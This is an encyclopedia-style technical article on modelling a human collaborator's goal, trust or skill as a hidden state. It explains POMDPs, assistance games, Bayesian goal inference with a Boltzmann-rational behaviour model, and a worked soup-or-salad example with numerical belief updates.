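# Modelling a human partner as an agent with a hidden state

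## The human partner as an agent with a hidden state

Modelling a human partner as an agent with a hidden state is a way of designing AI systems that work alongside people. The designer assumes that variables inside the person, such as her goal or how far she trusts the machine, influence her actions and that no sensor can measure them. The AI agent, called the assistant, therefore keeps a probability for each value those variables might have, updates the probabilities as she acts, and uses them to choose its own actions. The approach comes from planning theory and robotics. Researchers have tried it on tasks such as kitchen chores, table carrying, lane merging and advising decision-makers.

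Nearly all of this work uses the mathematics of Markov decision processes, a family of models in which an agent makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts. The state *s* describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past as well would not improve a prediction of what comes next. An action *a* is something the agent can do. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward function R(s, a) puts a number on how good that step was, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, lets later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected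 value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the second, and so on.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) provides a useful example, a kitchen game built for a user study. The state records where each of six ingredients is (shelf, table or bowl), whether the contents of the bowl are mixed or hot, and which shelf door is open. Actions include opening a door, fetching, pouring, mixing and heating. Every action except pouring carries a one-point penalty, so a good policy for a known recipe wastes few steps.

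An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. One observation rarely identifies the state, so the agent has to use its whole history, which it can compress into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. A policy then maps beliefs to actions. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, an action that brings no immediate reward, such as asking a question, can be worth taking just for the information it provides, because that information improves later choices.

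*When not to help* (2025) models a person this way. An AI adviser follows someone through a series of decisions and can either give advice or withhold it. The state contains the current task, the person's decision, her adherence to the AI's advice and her level of engagement. The adviser observes the task and the decision, but her adherence and engagement are hidden. The adviser's reward depends on whether she decides correctly. POMDPs whose state has both an observed part and a hidden part are common enough to have their own name, mixed-observability MDPs.

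The last member of the family is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents each have their own actions and observations. The next state depends on their joint actions, and they all share one reward function. A solution is a set of policies, one for each agent, and each policy may use only what its own agent has observed. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), for instance, a person and a robot take turns at a construction task. Both see what has been built so far, but each has a private view of the target that the other never sees. In a Dec-POMDP, the person can therefore be one of the planners, rather than part of the environment as in a POMDP, which has only one planner.

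### What can be hidden

The human partner's goal is the standard example of a hidden state. In Fern and colleagues' kitchen setting, the assistant could see every move a participant made but didn't know which of eight recipes she wanted to make. In another of their settings, a computer desktop, the goal was the folder the user wanted to reach. When the hidden variable determines the shared objective, it is called the reward parameter, written θ.

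A human partner's beliefs about the world may also be hidden, and they may be wrong. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. An engine burst that looks like a mistake under the game's real physics can be sensible under the physics the player imagines. The researchers inferred a model of that imagined physics from play on tasks with known goals. The model explained the players' actions better than the real physics did, and an assistant could use it to steer the craft where the player intended.

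Skill is a separate part of the partner's hidden state. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a household robot whose partner leaves a bulky object for it to carry. She may be following a plan, or she may be unable to lift the object. A joint plan that gives her the next heavy object will fail only in the second case. The researchers represent her capabilities as a list of yes-or-no variables. If a step needs a capability she lacks, her attempt leaves the world unchanged. On this account, her capabilities determine which behaviours are feasible, and her preferences help explain which of those she picks.

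In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observed that individual preferences for how to work vary a great deal, but people follow only a few broad strategies in a team. They sorted recorded action sequences into a handful of types and made the person's type the hidden variable. The preference was about what the *robot* should do, which the person's own movements reveal only indirectly.

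Two more variables, trust and willingness to adapt, concern the assistant itself. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a table-clearing study in which the robot could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the wine glass because they feared it would drop the glass. They shared the robot's goal of clearing the table but didn't trust it enough. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) models willingness to adapt in a task where a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. Either of them can face the door, but the robot's sensors find the exit better when the robot faces it. If the two disagree, the person switches to the robot's way at the next step with probability α, her adaptability, which ranges from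 0 if she never switches to 1 if she always switches immediately.

Different variables can explain the same behaviour. Someone who leaves the wine glass to the robot may trust the robot, may be unable to reach the glass, or may have meant to take the bottles first. A model that includes only one of these variables will attribute to it behaviour that the others caused. In practice, researchers treat one or two variables as hidden and assume that they know the rest. Tisnikar and colleagues take the goal as known while they estimate capabilities. Reddy and colleagues also needed known goals, and they report that without them, learning the player's beliefs correctly usually became too difficult.

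### Variables that stay put and variables that move

Some models hold the hidden variable constant. In Fern and colleagues' model, the person picks a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end, and in the table-carrying model, α does not change during the task. Tisnikar and colleagues assume that capabilities last over a whole series of tasks, which makes them worth learning. When the variable is constant, every action the person takes adds to the evidence about its value.

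A hidden variable that changes over time needs a transition function, and older evidence about it becomes less informative. *NOPA* (2023), a method for household helpers, includes such a function even for the person's goal. The probability of her next goal depends on her current one, the state of the home and what the helper has just done. Chen and colleagues let trust rise and fall with the robot's performance. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), models a driver who repeatedly meets the same robot car at a lane merge, using two variables that change at different speeds. Her momentary strategy, the weight she puts on getting ahead relative to staying safe, can shift quickly. Her impression of the car as assertive or defensive changes slowly over many encounters and influences her strategy, so she pushes ahead if she thinks the car is timid.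 This impression affects her driving only through her strategy, so the car has to infer it indirectly.

Whether a variable can be treated as fixed depends on the time span and on the assistant. Skill seems safe to treat as constant over a few chores, but in *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) it changed within a single study, partly because of the kind of help learners received. Across two simulated driving tasks with 60 learners in all, assistance that steered learners towards situations they could learn from produced gains in unassisted skill up to seven times those under ordinary shared control.

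### Part of the environment, or a second decision-maker

However many variables the designer hides, there remains a choice about what sort of thing the person is in the mathematics. Fern and colleagues make her part of the environment. Their hidden-goal MDP is the tuple

⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩

with states S, possible goals G, her actions A, the assistant's actions A′ (doing nothing is usually among them), a transition function T and a reward function R. I_S and I_G are the probabilities of the starting states and goals. The item to notice is π, her policy, which stands in the list on the same footing as the laws of the kitchen. It gives the probability of each of her actions for each state and goal, and it need not be a good policy. If the assistant knew her goal, it could fold her next move into the transition function and face an ordinary MDP. Since it does not, it is in one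 of several MDPs, one per goal, and has to work out which.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, take the same view in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that many studies use as a test bed. In each training episode, the partner follows a fixed policy drawn at random from a prepared population, and the AI agent experiences the partner's behaviour as part of how the game responds.

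*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker. In its model, now better known as the assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes. The problem description doesn't specify the person's policy because the solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot.

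That change gives her a reason to teach. Her reward depends on the robot's later actions, which depend on its belief about θ, and what she does now affects that belief. She may therefore do well to accept a little less reward on this step if her action gives the robot more information. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, she could make a cup of coffee efficiently while the robot watches, but she would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the backup supplies are. In the hidden-goal MDP she cannot choose an action in order to teach, because her policy depends only on the state and her goal, and neither includes the assistant's belief.

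The two views connect through the idea of a best response, the policy that gets the most reward against a fixed policy of the other player. If the person's policy is held fixed in the assistance game, the robot faces a planning problem in which she is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that classic inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal, is the robot's best response to someone who acts as if no robot existed. The policy the robot ascribes to her matters a good deal, because how its belief changes after an action depends on her entire policy, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. The same action can carry different information depending on whether she is absorbed in her own task or trying to be understood.

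The environment view is easier to apply. Designers can estimate π from records of people doing the task, and the view loses little accuracy when the person ignores what the assistant might be learning. It can also cover a person who reacts and changes, as Mun and colleagues' driver does, provided the model includes a rule for how she changes. The game view explains teaching, but it requires the person to anticipate how the assistant will interpret her behaviour. It also requires both to share the same reward. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) drops that condition when the robot has information that the person lacks. The robot then maximises its own reward function and tries to change her mind, so the argument for teaching no longer follows from the set-up.

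### The working parts

Under either view, a system of this kind has four parts. The *hidden state* is the list of variables that the assistant cannot observe. The *behaviour model* gives the probability of each human action for each value of the hidden state. The *belief update* raises the probability of the values under which the human's latest action was likely, and lowers the rest. The *action choice* uses the resulting belief to select the assistant's next action. The update and the choice repeat each time she acts.

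In Mun and colleagues' car, the parts are clearly separate. The hidden state is the driver's strategy and her impression of the car. The behaviour model is a formula for how she drives under each strategy. A filter updates the belief, and a separate planner chooses the manoeuvre, so engineers can replace the planner without changing the filter. The behaviour model is harder to isolate because the filter uses it to update the belief. An assistant can apply the rules of probability correctly and still reach a wrong belief if its model of how people act is inaccurate.

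### Two dishes

A small example has all these pieces in it. A person wants to make either soup or salad, with probability 1/2 each, and only she knows which. Each turn she fetches one of three things, and what the item is worth to her depends on the dish:

| Item she fetches | Worth if she wants soup | Worth if she wants salad |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | 2 | 0 |
| Lettuce | 0 | 2 |
| Bowl | 1 | 1 |

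The assistant sees what she fetches. It may wait, for a reward of 0, or ask her which dish she wants, for a reward of −1. It may also commit to a dish and start preparing it, but only once. The reward for committing is +5 if she wants that dish and −5 if she wants the other.

The hidden state is the dish, which is also the reward parameter θ, and it stays fixed throughout. The assistant's belief is a single number, the probability of soup, which starts at 1/2. The behaviour model is still missing, because the table fixes how much each item is worth to her but not how reliably she fetches the more valuable one. If she wants soup, she may fetch the onion every time or only somewhat more often than the bowl, and how much the assistant learns from seeing an onion on the counter depends on which she does.

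## Turning the two-player problem into a planning problem for the assistant

The two-dish example was incomplete because it didn't specify how the person chooses what to fetch. A designer can either write down a policy for her or compute the best policy for her together with the assistant's. Either way, a problem with two decision-makers becomes one with a single planner, which POMDP methods can handle at least in principle. The two approaches make different assumptions about her and need different amounts of computation.

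### The assistance game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game as the tuple

⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, A_H is the person's set of actions, and A_A is the assistant's. The transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) depends on both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) is the shared reward. P₀ is a joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

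Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the person observes θ, which never changes. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, and then see what the other did. In this version they act simultaneously. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the person act first so that the assistant can respond within the same step, and the two-dish example also works that way.

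Both players receive the reward, but the assistant's policy may depend only on the states and actions so far. The assistant cannot observe the reward directly, which would often reveal θ.

Both players also know P₀. The assistant needs it as a starting belief. The person needs it because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, a shared prior lets either player compute the assistant's belief under any policy she follows. If she knows that the assistant started at 1/2 and how it interprets an onion, she can work out what it believes once the onion is on the counter, though this is a lot to expect of someone who is cooking.

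θ is the only private information in the game. (Games in which she lacks information too need different methods.)

### Fixing her policy

Suppose the designer supplies her policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ). The planner's state is now the pair (s, θ), its actions are A_A, and one step of the dynamics is

P(s′, θ′, a_H | s, θ, a_A) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · 1[θ′ = θ]

The human acts according to her policy π_H, and the next world state depends on both actions. The last factor is 1 if θ is unchanged and 0 otherwise, so θ stays fixed. The assistant observes s′ and a_H, so only θ is hidden. The assistant's reward is R averaged over her possible actions. This is an ordinary POMDP, and its solution is the assistant's best response to π_H. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an assistance-POMDP.

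If the human always fetches the most valuable item, the two-dish POMDP is trivial, because the assistant can wait until she fetches an onion or a lettuce and then commit to that dish. If she often takes the bowl regardless of which dish she is cooking, the assistant has to decide whether asking a question is worth losing a point. The POMDP is constructed the same way in both cases.

The designer has to know the human's policy, and that policy must not depend on what the assistant believes or plans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) explains that if the human anticipates the assistant, the "environment" behaves differently for each plan the assistant considers, which a POMDP doesn't allow.

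Even with her policy given, the problem can be very hard. The hidden-goal MDP is an instance of this reduction, with the goal as θ. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for it.

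The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula made of many clauses is true, where the formula must hold for every value of the first variable, some value of the second, every value of the third, and so on. The person's hidden goal is one of the clauses. She sets the "every" variables by flipping coins, the assistant sets the "some" variables, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if her clause comes out true. It can be certain of that reward only if the whole formula is true, so anyone who could solve the assistance problem could also solve the puzzle.

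The result holds even when the world is deterministic, which is a little surprising because POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete, a class generally thought to be easier. Here the randomness comes from the person's actions instead. Fern and colleagues call such instances pathological, since her random actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it's too late to use the information. The proof rules out a method that is fast in every case (unless much of complexity theory is wrong), but it doesn't show that helping someone is hard when her actions reveal her goal early.

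### Letting a coordinator choose for both

The other approach searches for the pair of human and assistant policies with the highest expected reward. In general this means solving a Dec-POMDP, which is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The problem is hard because each player's action may depend on everything that player alone has observed. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a policy has to assign an action to every one of them.

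An assistance game has far less private information than that, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a construction from decentralised control. The construction adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, which is the states and the actions. At each step, the coordinator gives each player a rule that maps the player's private information to an action. The assistant has no private information, so its rule is just an action. The person's private information is θ, so her rule is a function δ from Θ to A_H, such as "fetch the onion if you want soup and the lettuce if you want salad".

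She takes the action that the rule prescribes for her θ. The coordinator, who wrote the rule, then eliminates every θ for which it prescribed a different action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Under the onion-or-lettuce rule, one fetch takes the belief from 1/2 to certainty, while under the rule "fetch the bowl in either case", the belief stays at 1/2.

The coordinator is therefore a single planner facing a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this POMDP has |S| · |Θ| states, and that for any pair of policies in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations. Here the hidden state doesn't grow with the length of the game, which is the source of the exponential saving.

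A corollary is that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, which together form a sufficient statistic. The coordinator holds the same belief because it sees what the assistant sees. If two different mornings in the kitchen lead to the same state and belief, the assistant can act identically from then on without doing worse. The human needs only θ, the state and that belief to choose her own action.

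### The cost of listing her rules

The coordinator has few hidden states but a huge number of actions. Each action is a rule for her together with an action for the assistant, which gives

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_A|

possibilities. With two dishes and three items there are 3² = 9 rules for her. The assistant has four actions (wait, ask, commit to soup, commit to salad), so the coordinator has 36. With ten dishes and the same three items there are 59,049 rules, and 708,588 actions once the assistant can commit to any of the ten. POMDP algorithms cope badly with large action sets.

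Malik and colleagues found that the planner never needs to list the rules. A standard exact method builds conditional plans for the assistant, working backwards from the last step. A plan σ consists of an action a_A to take now and, for each thing she might do, a plan to continue with, σ(a_H). When the algorithm evaluates σ, it has therefore already settled how the assistant will react to each of her actions. She knows θ, so she knows the full state, and the algorithm can work out her best action directly:

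V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · V_σ(a_H)(s′, θ)

V_σ(s, θ) is the value of following σ from state s if the true parameter is θ. In their version, the reward depends only on the state and θ. The update is a Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. They added the maximisation over a_H.

Suppose the assistant plans to commit to soup if she fetches the onion, commit to salad if she fetches the lettuce, and wait if she fetches the bowl. Counting only this turn, if she wants soup, the onion is worth 2 + 5 = 7, the lettuce 0 − 5 = −5 and the bowl 1, so she fetches the onion. By the same arithmetic, she fetches the lettuce if she wants salad. Working out her choices takes six sums, three for each dish, instead of a comparison of nine rules. With ten dishes, it would take 30 sums instead of a comparison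 of 59,049 rules.

The shortcut works only if she knows the full state. If she were unsure about part of it, she couldn't choose the best action separately for each state, because she wouldn't know which one she was in.

Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and that it cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of order |A_H|^|Θ|. They tested it on a cooking game in which each player prepares one ingredient or nothing at each step, and both earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the modified method handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the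 modified method took five seconds.

Both methods slowed down much more when the researchers added ingredients than when they added recipes. This fits the structure of the problem, because the update removes the list of her rules but not the assistant's plans, and each plan needs a response to every action she might take. Even the two-dish example has 4³ = 64 ways to assign one of the assistant's four actions to each of the three items. A problem like the building game of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, is too large for exact methods and needs approximate solutions.

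The modified update also allows the person to make mistakes, whereas the coordinator's solution is optimal for the assistant only if she never does. Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum over her actions with an average, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. These probabilities have to depend on the values of her actions, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks better actions more often but not always. She may therefore choose a worse action, but she still knows how the assistant will respond to everything she might do.

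### An optimal pair is not a prediction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the optimal pair of policies is the best a person and an assistant could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ. Computing that pair is different from predicting what she will do, because designers can program only the assistant's policy.

Her half of the optimal pair of policies can also be strange. In one of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved, she wants either tomato soup or a sandwich. The optimal policy has her prepare tomatoes if she wants soup and do nothing if she wants a sandwich, so the assistant treats her idleness as a request for a sandwich. This works when both players know the solution, but a person who doesn't know it might well start a sandwich by reaching for the bread.

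The researchers used a simulated game with four recipes to measure how much such a mismatch reduces success. When the simulated person played her half of the optimal pair of strategies, the two made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even with some random error in her choices. When she acted as if she were cooking alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if she also made errors. These figures are averages over assistants trained with different models of her.

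There may also be several optimal pairs. Change the two-dish example so that she can fetch only a red bowl or a blue bowl, each worth 1 for either dish. "Red for soup, blue for salad" is an optimal code, and so is the reverse. Either earns 1 + 5 = 6 if both players use it. If they use different codes, the assistant commits to the wrong dish every time and they earn 1 − 5 = −4. If the assistant ignores the colour and asks her, they earn 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The assistant should therefore rely on a colour code only if it is at least 90% sure that she uses the same one. A planner that solves the coordinator's problem doesn't make this calculation, because it chooses the code for both players.

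Requiring each policy to be a best response to the other does not help much either. If the assistant always asks, she has no reason to choose the bowls by colour, and if she picks them at random, the assistant does best to ask. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, yet together they earn 5 when they could have earned 6.

Hadfield-Menell examines a harsher case, in which the person is still learning which of several options is best and uses her actions only to signal to the assistant. Some ways of encoding these signals allow the pair to learn as well as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant assumes a different code from the one she uses.

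Sometimes the human and the assistant can derive a code from the task itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use what the human would do alone as a common reference point, much as two people who forgot to set a meeting time might both pick noon. They also identify a class of games in which she can signal any goal without giving up any reward. For these games, computing an optimal pair takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_A|, no more than if the assistant already knew θ. This removes the computational problem for that class, but she still has to settle on the same reference point as the assistant.

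### Learning a pair through repeated play

People who often work together usually develop some understanding without a coordinator. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether, and how fast, two separate learners can reach a good pair of policies this way.

Their game lasts T rounds. In each round, the person observes that round's preference θₜ and acts once, the assistant sees her action and responds once, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original assistance game, the preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward, although not what another response would have earned.

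They measure success by assistance regret. Add up what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all T rounds, chosen with hindsight, and subtract what the two players really earned. Their guarantee uses a weaker benchmark, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's total:

(1 − 1/e) · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward the players received in round t. They give algorithms for both players that keep this quantity to order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, with a running time polynomial in T and in the numbers of preferences and actions. The average shortfall per round then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Even in the long run, the guarantee allows the pair to lose up to 37% of what the best pair would have earned.

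The proof starts with a single planner that controls both players. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best reply is easy to find, so the planner only has to choose the assistant's response to each human action. Each action-and-response pair is like an item on a menu, from which the human picks whatever best suits her current preference. A new item helps only when she prefers it to everything already on the menu, so each addition tends to help less as the menu grows. Good approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

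The human can replace the shared planner by running its algorithm herself on her past preferences and playing her half of the result. The assistant doesn't know what she computed, so it runs a separate learning algorithm for each of her actions and learns by trial which response works best. This works if she changes her policy rarely and the assistant adjusts quickly when she does. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her communicate a new assistant policy through a sequence of actions, the regret falls to order √T, so halving the average shortfall per round takes only four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether that rate is possible without the prior agreement.

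The 63%, however, is a real barrier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with manageable regret unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. They start from a classic covering problem, which is to pick k of many overlapping sets so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Each element represents a possible preference, each set represents something the assistant can do, and the person has k actions that serve only as signals. The assistant earns 1 if the set it picks contains the person's preference. With k signals it can use at most k sets, so the best code solves the covering problem, and beating 1 − 1/e on that problem is NP-hard. The obstacle would remain even if one planner controlled both players and knew how likely each preference was. It comes from having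 more preferences than signals, which is probably normal when people communicate through their actions.

The guarantee requires the person to run a fairly sophisticated optimisation algorithm and keep her policy stable while the assistant catches up. Her preferences must also follow a sequence fixed before play begins. If they can depend on what the players do, then for any learning algorithm there is some sequence of preferences that makes it fail. With three possible preferences and two signals, for example, the best fixed pair earns at least 2/3 per round on average, but preferences chosen to thwart the players can limit them to 1/2. Real preferences are unlikely to match this worst case, but the guarantee does not cover a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant's help.

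## Inferring the hidden state from what the person does

An onion on the counter is evidence for soup only if the person was more likely to fetch it for soup than for salad. To learn from her actions, the assistant needs a behaviour model, which supplies those two probabilities, and Bayes' rule, which turns them into a belief:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

P(θ) is the belief before she acts, P(a | θ) is the probability the behaviour model gives her action *a* if the parameter is θ, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If an action is seven times as likely under soup as under salad, it multiplies the odds of soup over salad by seven, whatever they were before.

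### The Boltzmann model

If the behaviour model has her always take the best action, she would never fetch lettuce when making soup. Fetching a single lettuce therefore reduces the probability of soup to zero, and no number of onions can raise it again. If she fetches one of each, both dishes have probability zero, and Bayes' rule fails because it requires dividing by zero.

The usual remedy is to assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, so that even her worst actions keep some probability:

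P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting sensibly afterwards, if the parameter is θ. The sum is over all the actions she could have taken. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours the better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she takes the best action almost every time. The odds of her choosing one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their values), so only differences in value matter. Doubling every reward in the task has the same effect as doubling β, so a value like β = 1 can't be interpreted until the designer has fixed the units of reward.

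In the two-dish example, the worth of each item can serve as Q. With β = 1, the three exponentials for someone who wants soup are e² ≈ 7.39 for the onion, e ≈ 2.72 for the bowl and 1 for the lettuce, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that total gives the behaviour model that the example lacked:

| Item she fetches | Probability if she wants soup | Probability if she wants salad |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | 0.665 | 0.090 |
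| Lettuce | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Bowl | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The belief in soup starts at 1/2. One onion raises it to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090) = 0.881, and a second raises it to 0.982. A bowl changes nothing, since she is equally likely to fetch one for either dish. With β = 0.5, one onion raises the belief only to 0.731, and a second raises it to 0.881. β describes how careful she is, so the assistant will be too sure or too hesitant if its value for β is wrong.

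*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that an action is informative only relative to what the person could have done instead. The denominator in the Boltzmann formula accounts for these alternatives. If the kitchen has run out of onions, she can fetch only lettuce or a bowl. She now fetches a bowl with probability 0.731 if she wants soup and 0.269 if she wants salad, so seeing her fetch one raises the belief in soup from 1/2 to 0.731, because she could have fetched lettuce instead.

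### Planning as if one were the person

The table in the two-dish example lists the value of each item, but in most tasks nobody can write the values down. The value of walking towards the fridge, for example, depends on what is in the fridge, what she needs from it and how far away it is. The assistant can use inverse planning, in which it gets Q by solving the planning problem she would face for each possible θ, and then compares what she does with what a planner with that θ would do.

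Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea as an account of how people interpret each other's actions. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three lettered goals and rated how likely each goal was at various points. In the model, each step carried a penalty roughly equal to its length, so the Boltzmann formula gave a direct route to a goal a higher probability than a roundabout one.

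Participants inferred different goals from the same route depending on the surroundings. In some mazes, a solid wall stood in the way and the dot went around it. This was about equally good evidence for goals A and B, since the shortest path to either went around the wall. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that gave a shorter path to B. When the dot took the same route around the wall, participants thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model's probability for B fell in the same way.

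The main advantage of inverse planning is that it needs no recorded behaviour from a new environment, such as a maze or kitchen, because the assistant can plan there itself. Its main drawbacks are that the assistant has to plan once for every θ it considers, and that its planner has to weigh the downsides of actions as the person does.

Recent work has mostly made those costs more realistic. Earlier models treated the person as a point on a grid. That works for someone walking down a corridor, but not for someone in a wheelchair or someone carrying four toy blocks under her chin. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) gave the planner a simplified body, objects with weight, and a rough physics simulation. A plan's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, and they measured cost as the kinetic energy of the movements. In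 one of their puzzles, an efficient builder picks up a red block so that the blocks resting on it drop into their final positions. A planner that ignores gravity would provide no basis for predicting that move.

Sixty participants judged what a builder was making, or which of several actions the builder would take. The model's answers closely matched theirs. It did better than the same planner without the physics, simple rules based on distance, and ChatGPT 5, a vision-language model that OpenAI has since superseded. This advantage also held under other measures of cost.

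People also consider their relationships when they choose how to act. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* treats an action as something two people do together and adds a penalty that depends on their relationship. A model that combined this penalty with the value of the goal and the physical effort matched people's judgments best. If someone walked around a table to get the salt rather than ask a stranger to pass it, an assistant that ignored such penalties might conclude that she wanted something else on the far side.

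These studies compare a model's guesses with those of human onlookers. This is a slightly imperfect test for an assistant, which needs to be right about what the person wants, because onlookers can make the same mistakes as the model. Still, people guess each other's goals well enough that a model that disagrees with them badly is probably missing something.

Inverse planning can also infer a person's beliefs about the world along with her goal. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, treats the observed person as a planner in a POMDP and infers both.

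### When the hidden state can change

So far θ has stayed fixed, and the assistant could simply apply Bayes' rule again after each action. If the hidden state can change, the assistant has to allow for a change before it uses the new action. The resulting method, the Bayes filter, has two steps. Write *z* for the hidden state, which may be a goal or anything else:

Predict: b⁻(z′) = Σ_z P(z′ | z, s, a_A) · b(z)

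Correct: b′(z′) = η · P(a_H | s′, z′) · b⁻(z′)

In the prediction, b(z) is the old belief that the hidden state was *z*, *s* is the situation at that time and a_A is what the assistant then did. P(z′ | z, s, a_A) is the probability that the hidden state has since moved from *z* to z′. Summing over every old value *z* gives b⁻(z′), the belief before any new evidence. In the correction, s′ is the new situation, a_H is the action the person takes in it, and the behaviour model gives P(a_H | s′, z′). The factor η scales the new belief b′ so that it sums to 1. If the hidden state never changes, the prediction leaves the belief unchanged, so the update is just Bayes' rule.

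The prediction includes the assistant's own action because that action may change her mind. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, used this filter for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. As in the table-carrying task, she may switch at any step to the bottle the robot seems to have chosen. They argue that the robot needs a belief about her goal and can't just read that goal off the joystick, because pushing the arm straight ahead may be equally likely for either bottle, and people overshoot or push the wrong way by mistake.

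Suppose now that the person in the two-dish example may change her mind, with probability 0.1, before each action after the first. One onion again gives 0.881. The prediction step then lowers this to 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805, and the second onion raises it to 0.968. If she now fetches a lettuce, the two assistants part company:

| Fetched so far | Belief in soup, goal fixed | Belief in soup, goal may switch |
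|---|---|---|
| Onion | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Onion, onion | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| Onion, onion, lettuce | 0.881 | 0.485 |
| Onion, onion, lettuce, lettuce | 0.500 | 0.114 |

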